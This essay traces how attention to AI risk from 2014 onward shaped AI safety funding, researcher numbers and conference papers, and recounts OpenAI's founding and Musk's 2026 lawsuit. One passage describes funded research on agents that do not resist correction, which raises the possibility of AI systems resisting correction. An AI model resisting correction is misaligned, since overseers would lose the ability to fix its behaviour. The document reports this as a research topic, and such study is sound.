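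Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine learning systems, describes a change of mind that began with GPT-2. OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the model's implications, and Carlini went as Google's representative because he wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of ruthless efficiency*, he says he was correct about GPT-2, which did no harm, but "for the wrong reasons". The model was harmless only because it was incompetent, and he now thinks the people who warned about future versions had the better argument. In autumn 2025 he gave a keynote to language-model researchers on whether such systems were worth their risks, which he published as *Are large language models worth it?* (2025).

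Carlini's story suggests how the staged release could have had a delayed effect. The release did not convince him in 2019, but it made him take a position that he later had to reconsider as the models improved. This is only one story, though, and researchers who still think OpenAI was being silly are less likely to write about it than those who changed their minds.

ChatGPT did not convince everyone at once either. In April 2023, five months after its release, Krueger (2023) complained in the *New Scientist* article *Facing AI extinction* that many researchers still played down the danger. The survey that October supports him, since researchers' estimates of the risk had not risen. But some of those who did speak out had far more influence than most researchers, and the survey did not measure this. Bengio was one of its 2,778 respondents, and his answers counted for no more than a doctoral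 student's. When he and Hinton signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, the press and governments took notice because of who they were.

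## Where the money and people went

In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In December he and several others announced OpenAI, a laboratory that aimed to build advanced AI itself. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he went on to give OpenAI at least $38 million. The attention AI received in those years therefore helped fund safety research, but it also helped start a company whose products, especially ChatGPT, intensified the competition to build more capable systems. Some critics think the harm from OpenAI far outweighs any good the safety research did.

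### What Musk's $10 million bought

On 1 July 2015 the organisers of the Puerto Rico conference announced the winners of their grant competition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants would share about $7 million over up to three years. The $11 million in the title is Musk's pledge plus $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, and the institute kept about $4 million to spend later on whatever looked most promising. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists $6.5 million for the first round.

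More than a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy and policy at Oxford and Cambridge. The other grants averaged about $150,000. Three teams, including one at Berkeley, worked on how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. This is difficult because the usual algorithms assume that people always choose the best means to their ends. If someone put off a tax return until the last night, a program might infer that they preferred to do it then. Owain Evans's project aimed to develop methods that allow for procrastination and impulse.

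Paul Christiano proposed a system that would act as its human operator would have acted if consulted. He saw that the system might predict the operator wrongly, and that some matters might be too complex for the operator to judge without help. Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president, wanted programs to detect situations their designers had not foreseen, and then to act cautiously or ask a person. At MIRI, Benja Fallenstein planned simple mathematical models of agents that do not resist correction. Other winners studied legal liability, the future of work and human control over weapons.

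Even a small grant could have visible results. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports an award of $49,310. Together with a little money from Bostrom's institute, this was enough to pay one part-time researcher until September 2016. AI Impacts helped run the first large survey of machine learning researchers in spring 2016.

The programme was less successful at reaching the people who were driving progress. Open Philanthropy noted that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. The organisers had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly because such a small grant did not justify a long application. Musk's terms also limited the round to $6 million, at $2 million a year for three years. Funding one-year projects would have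 left some of the money for the second and third years unspent, and Open Philanthropy's contribution helped to solve this problem.

Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some winners, though perhaps not most, would have found money elsewhere, so the programme probably added less research than its budget suggests. It still made a noticeable difference to a very small field. AI Impacts estimates that groups working explicitly on the risk from superintelligence spent $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. It assumes that the winners spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their grants, or about $2.5 million, in 2016. If so, the programme could account for roughly three-quarters of the increase.

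Spending had already nearly doubled in 2015, from $1.75 million the year before, mostly because MIRI grew and companies began to do some safety research. Some of the later growth may not reflect more research, because the estimate counts each company researcher as $300,000 a year. Someone who left a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI could therefore add ten times as much to the total while doing the same amount of work.

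### Open Philanthropy's later spending

Open Philanthropy soon became a much larger funder than Musk's programme. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 Open Philanthropy saw at least a 10% chance that AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution by 2036. It based this estimate partly on how fast AI was improving. It did not know which policies would help, so it paid for academic research, new institutions and training, and deliberately funded people who disagreed with one another.

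No single source gives Open Philanthropy's spending for every year using the same definition. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, adds up grants from public databases and repeats an older estimate for 2019. The figures from 2024 on come from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published by Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called.

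| Year | US dollars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 million | Its share of the Future of Life Institute's grants |
| 2017 | 30 million | One grant to OpenAI |
| 2019 | about 40 million | All AI safety giving by effective altruists, estimated from Open Philanthropy's database |
| 2023 | 46 million | Its AI safety grants, as an outsider counted them |
| 2024 | 168 million | Its own total for technical safety, security and training people for the field |
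| 2025 | 351 million | The same |
| 2026 | over 1 billion (expected) | The same |

The apparent jump between 2023 and 2024 is unreliable because the definition changes there. The doubling in 2025 and the expected near-tripling in 2026 are more reliable. The acceleration also shows in a comparison with earlier grants. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* fits a straight line to the organisation's 107 AI grants from 2015 to 2021 and finds that the yearly total rose by about $9 million a year. The fit is loose because a single grant covering several years can inflate one year's total. If the line is extended to 2025, it predicts $105 million, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving says it committed.

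Coefficient Giving attributes the recent rush to rapid technical progress, AI programs that write software, the revenue growth of AI companies and a possible wave of new donors. All of these are much later than the four candidate events. But Coefficient Giving, which now spends the money, had made AI a priority in March 2015, two months after its staff attended the Puerto Rico conference. The conference may have influenced who was ready to spend on AI safety once the case for it looked urgent.

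Funding for some kinds of research can also fall while the total rises. Longterm Wiki reproduces an analysis of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, excluding those for evaluations (tests of what AI models can do). By this count, the grants fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, and to a projected $11 million in 2024. After ChatGPT, then, money for technical work seems to have shifted from making systems safe toward measuring dangerous abilities.

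The timing of other donors' giving does not match the four events either. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021, a year in which none of the events took place. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, lists eleven funders whose expected giving for the year totals about $1.8 billion. That total counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

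### Counting researchers and papers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research in 2025, and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same writer's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. To make the count, the writer listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and intuitively guessed the size of each.

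The figures for earlier years are much less accurate, because the method counts every organisation at its current size from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers, for example, appear in the count for 2010, when DeepMind was founded. The method gives about 50 people for 2015, but a reader who was around at the time remembered at most 30, and the writer agreed that 50 was too high. AI Impacts estimated that at the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google laboratory, had about one each.

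With staff numbers fixed, the curve can rise only when a new organisation appears, so the founding dates of the listed groups are more useful. For published research, the best series starts in 2019. It uses a language model to classify papers as about AI safety or not, based on the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 by the three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

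| Year | Technical safety groups founded | Safety papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | – | – |
| 2015 | 0 | – | – |
| 2016 | 5 | – | – |
| 2017 | 1 | – | – |
| 2018 | 2 | – | – |
| 2019 | 0 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 3 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 9 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 14 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 10 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 15 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 5 (to September) | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | – | 999 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% |

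The small rise in new groups in 2016 is consistent with an effect from the Puerto Rico grants or AlphaGo, but some of the dates are doubtful. The list shows David Krueger as leading a Cambridge group from 2016, when he was still a student in Montreal. It also dates OpenAI to 2016, though OpenAI was founded in December 2015. The list may also omit early groups that closed quickly, which would make the first years look emptier than they were.

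Growth accelerated more clearly in 2021 and 2022, when 23 groups started, most or all of them before ChatGPT. GPT-3 had appeared in 2020, several safety researchers left OpenAI around the start of 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. GPT-2's staged release is the closest in time of the four candidate events, but nothing in the list connects the new groups with it.

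The number of AI safety papers rose sharply only later. In 2019, five years after *Superintelligence* and four after Musk's grants, the three conferences accepted only nine, out of 2,701 papers in total. The number more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, about when one would expect research begun after ChatGPT to appear. The series doesn't cover the years before 2019, and it excludes workshop papers and preprints, where much early safety work appeared. It also includes studies of how to stop users from tricking a chatbot, which companies would want even if nobody feared superintelligence.

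The organisers and donors who kept the safety field going can take much of the credit for its early years, but most of the recent growth has come from outside the old safety community. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the compilers could check.

### How OpenAI began

OpenAI's founders said from the start that the danger of AI was one reason to build it. The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Sam Altman for the launch, and Scott Alexander quotes the interview in *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay from the same month. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and wanted everyone to be able to use it, so that the power would not belong to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Musk said that some people favoured many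 AIs and others a few, and that many was probably better. The danger they described was mainly that one company or one villain would control the machine, whereas Bostrom worried that nobody would control it.

Musk gave a more personal explanation in April 2026, when his lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, came to trial in Oakland. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," he told the court, as Roytburg reports. According to Musk, the Google co-founder predicted that AI would bring utopia and thought Musk wrong to favour humans over digital life. Musk dated the conversation to 2015, while his biographer, Walter Isaacson, describes a very similar argument at a birthday party in 2013. Musk and Page may well have argued more than once, but if the decisive quarrel took place in 2013, it came before the book, the warnings and the conference.

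OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had wanted control and resented losing it, though they did not dispute that he had talked about danger. Under questioning from his own lawyer, Musk said that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, but he later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* describes hours of cross-examination in which William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, implied that Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge. Musk also said that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and Savitt asked whether anyone else had described the meeting that way. Obama's remark in 2016 that he had spoken to "folks like Elon Musk" slightly supports the claim.

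In his testimony, Altman used one of the fears behind OpenAI's founding against Musk. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Altman said they had started OpenAI partly because no one person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), however well-intentioned. He said Musk had then asked for 90% of the shares in a planned for-profit company and suggested that control might pass to his children when he died. Musk's side had Brockman's private journal, in which Brockman noted that he could make as much as $1 billion if OpenAI became a for-profit company.

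Musk lost his case on 18 May, when the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as late, the court never had to decide whose account of the founding was true, and Musk's story about Page remains one party's version. But Musk and Altman both said that they had feared leaving advanced AI in the wrong hands. Their agreement is better evidence of that motive than either man's word alone, because they are opponents who agree on little else.

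### The charge that attention did harm

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI's founding was a disaster. In his view, people in the field had begun to cooperate over the danger by 2015, and the launch destroyed that cooperation by making everyone ask who would own the AI. He wrote in 2021 that it had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that everything else the people involved had done in their lives was a rounding error compared with this harm.

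If he is right, the harm also outweighs the grants, research groups, papers and Musk's warnings. It would count against anyone who helped bring OpenAI about by publicising the risk, possibly including Yudkowsky himself. The physicist Michael Nielsen has argued, more broadly and mildly, that creating DeepMind and OpenAI and speeding up AI may be among the largest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy repeated this argument in a 2021 interview, without endorsing it, as a way raising awareness could have done harm.

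In December 2015, Scott Alexander objected to openness in AI research. He imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests a machine until he is sure of it, and Dr Amoral, who does not test his. Suppose Dr Good needs ten years to learn how to build a superintelligence and three more to test it, while Dr Amoral, working alone, would need fifteen. Dr Good finishes first, in year 13, if he keeps his results private, but if he publishes them in year 10, Dr Amoral can build the machine at once. The figures are invented, but they show how openness lets the least careful team decide how long everyone has for testing.

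Alexander accepted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because many people would then have systems of similar strength. He thought openness was too risky if progress came in a sudden leap. He was also unconvinced by the danger OpenAI wanted to prevent, arguing that governments could break up a monopoly and that even a world under Google's rule would be far better than extinction.

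OpenAI did not keep to the open-publishing plan that Alexander criticised. It withheld GPT-2 for months and never released GPT-3 for download. According to KTVU, Altman said OpenAI formally dropped its open-source commitment in 2022 to avoid speeding up its competitors. This weakens Alexander's objection to publishing, but OpenAI was still in a race if it kept secrets because of its competitors.

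Benjamin Hoffman, a former analyst at GiveWell, warned about a race between AI laboratories in a 2017 essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. DeepMind had a comfortable lead, he wrote, and could have stopped to check its work if it came close to something dangerous. Once a laboratory has a credible rival, each has to wonder whether the other will cut corners. One skips some tests because it trusts itself more than its competitor. The competitor notices the hurry and skips some too, so both can end up less careful than either wanted to be.

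Hoffman thought OpenAI's research would probably have little to do with superintelligence. In that case, he argued, it was drawing money, attention and talented recruits away from people working on the real problem. His main evidence was Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, its largest to anyone at that point, which gave Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, and Bostrom's and Stuart Russell's research centres combined.

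Events have supported his first worry more than his second. OpenAI's language models became central to the development of general-purpose AI. The safety field's funding grew enormously after 2017, so the grant did not leave the field short of money for long, though it may have hurt the smaller groups in the meantime.

Testimony at the trial includes a rare example of someone wanting to build AI faster out of fear. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, described a staff meeting in February 2018 where Musk explained why he was leaving. Achiam understood him to want to build AGI very quickly because he was afraid of what others would do with it. When Achiam said this sounded reckless, Musk called him a "jackass". Dario Amodei later gave Achiam a golden donkey trophy with the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam is not a neutral witness, since he owns a stake in OpenAI worth more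 than $50 million, but his account fits Hoffman's description of how a race begins.

### What OpenAI's defenders answer

OpenAI's defenders reply that the race had already begun. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, and AlphaGo beat a professional Go player in October 2015, two months before OpenAI's launch. Even Alexander reported that people in the field had told him competition was intensifying and teams were moving faster than anyone had expected. He thought OpenAI might be "an act of desperation", an attempt by careful people to get far enough ahead for some safety research to happen at all.

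Defenders also point out that safety researchers took part in the discussions before the founding, so the founders had heard the objections. The two circles certainly overlapped. Conn records that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever spoke at a Future of Life Institute dinner in San Francisco in June 2015, alongside Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn. But the researchers may have taken part in the discussions without approving of the outcome. Hoffman talked to many people who worried about AI risk, and they often tried to make a good case for OpenAI, but none would say that they themselves thought it had been a good idea.

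The defence can also point to the work OpenAI paid for. Christiano and Amodei both joined the company, and Hoffman acknowledged that Christiano was still doing safety research there. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. At the trial, Zico Kolter, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people now work on safety at the company. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a figure of only 15 technical researchers and 10 people in governance. Kolter was counting staff who build guardrails and investigate users, and he was defending the company on whose board he sits, which helps explain the difference.

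Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. In the same count, Anthropic has 40 technical safety researchers, more than any other company listed. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models, and by the time of the trial both were preparing to sell shares to the public. A critic can therefore argue that OpenAI's launch led to a second company competing to build advanced AI, as well as a second safety team.

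### What would have happened without OpenAI?

Critics can blame the attention of 2014 and 2015 for OpenAI only if OpenAI would not have existed without it, which is plausible but uncertain. The founders talked about the danger of AI, and Altman was recommending *Superintelligence* in the months before the launch. But Musk had been worried since 2012, and he might have funded a rival to Google even if Bostrom had never published the book. General concern about AI was probably necessary for OpenAI, but the case that any single public event was necessary is much weaker.

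A critic also has to assume that AI would have developed more slowly or more carefully without OpenAI. There is little evidence of the cooperation Yudkowsky thinks was lost. People from DeepMind, Google and the universities had met on friendly terms in Puerto Rico in 2015 and signed a mild letter, but they had not agreed to share dangerous results, slow down or inspect one another's work. Musk told Isaacson that Google's safety council was worthless after a single meeting.

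There is better evidence that OpenAI sped up the race. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, so others had the main ingredient. But OpenAI built GPT-3 and released ChatGPT to the public. Berger and Oehlsen write that governments, especially those of the United States and China, began to prioritize competing in AI after ChatGPT came out. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that his company had been interested in OpenAI because Google's advances were leaving Microsoft behind. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would probably have looked for another way to catch up, though perhaps not as soon or as successfully. Nobody can say whether today's systems arrived six months or several years earlier because of OpenAI, and Yudkowsky's verdict depends on how much time was lost and how much safety research it would have allowed.

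OpenAI's defenders, by contrast, need the race to have gone about as fast without OpenAI, but the safety work to have depended on it. They tend to apply a double standard here. If Google would have built powerful models anyway, then Christiano and Amodei would probably have worked on safety anyway. Christiano had his own grant from Musk's programme in 2015, and Amodei was reviewing its proposals for Open Philanthropy that spring. The best argument for OpenAI is that it let such people study language models that no university could afford to train. But if the critics are right, studying those models would have been less urgent if OpenAI had not hurried to build them.

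The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large part of OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, but may give $250 million in 2026, 25 times Musk's pledge. The foundation's money comes from the commercial success of the models whose development the critics wanted to slow.
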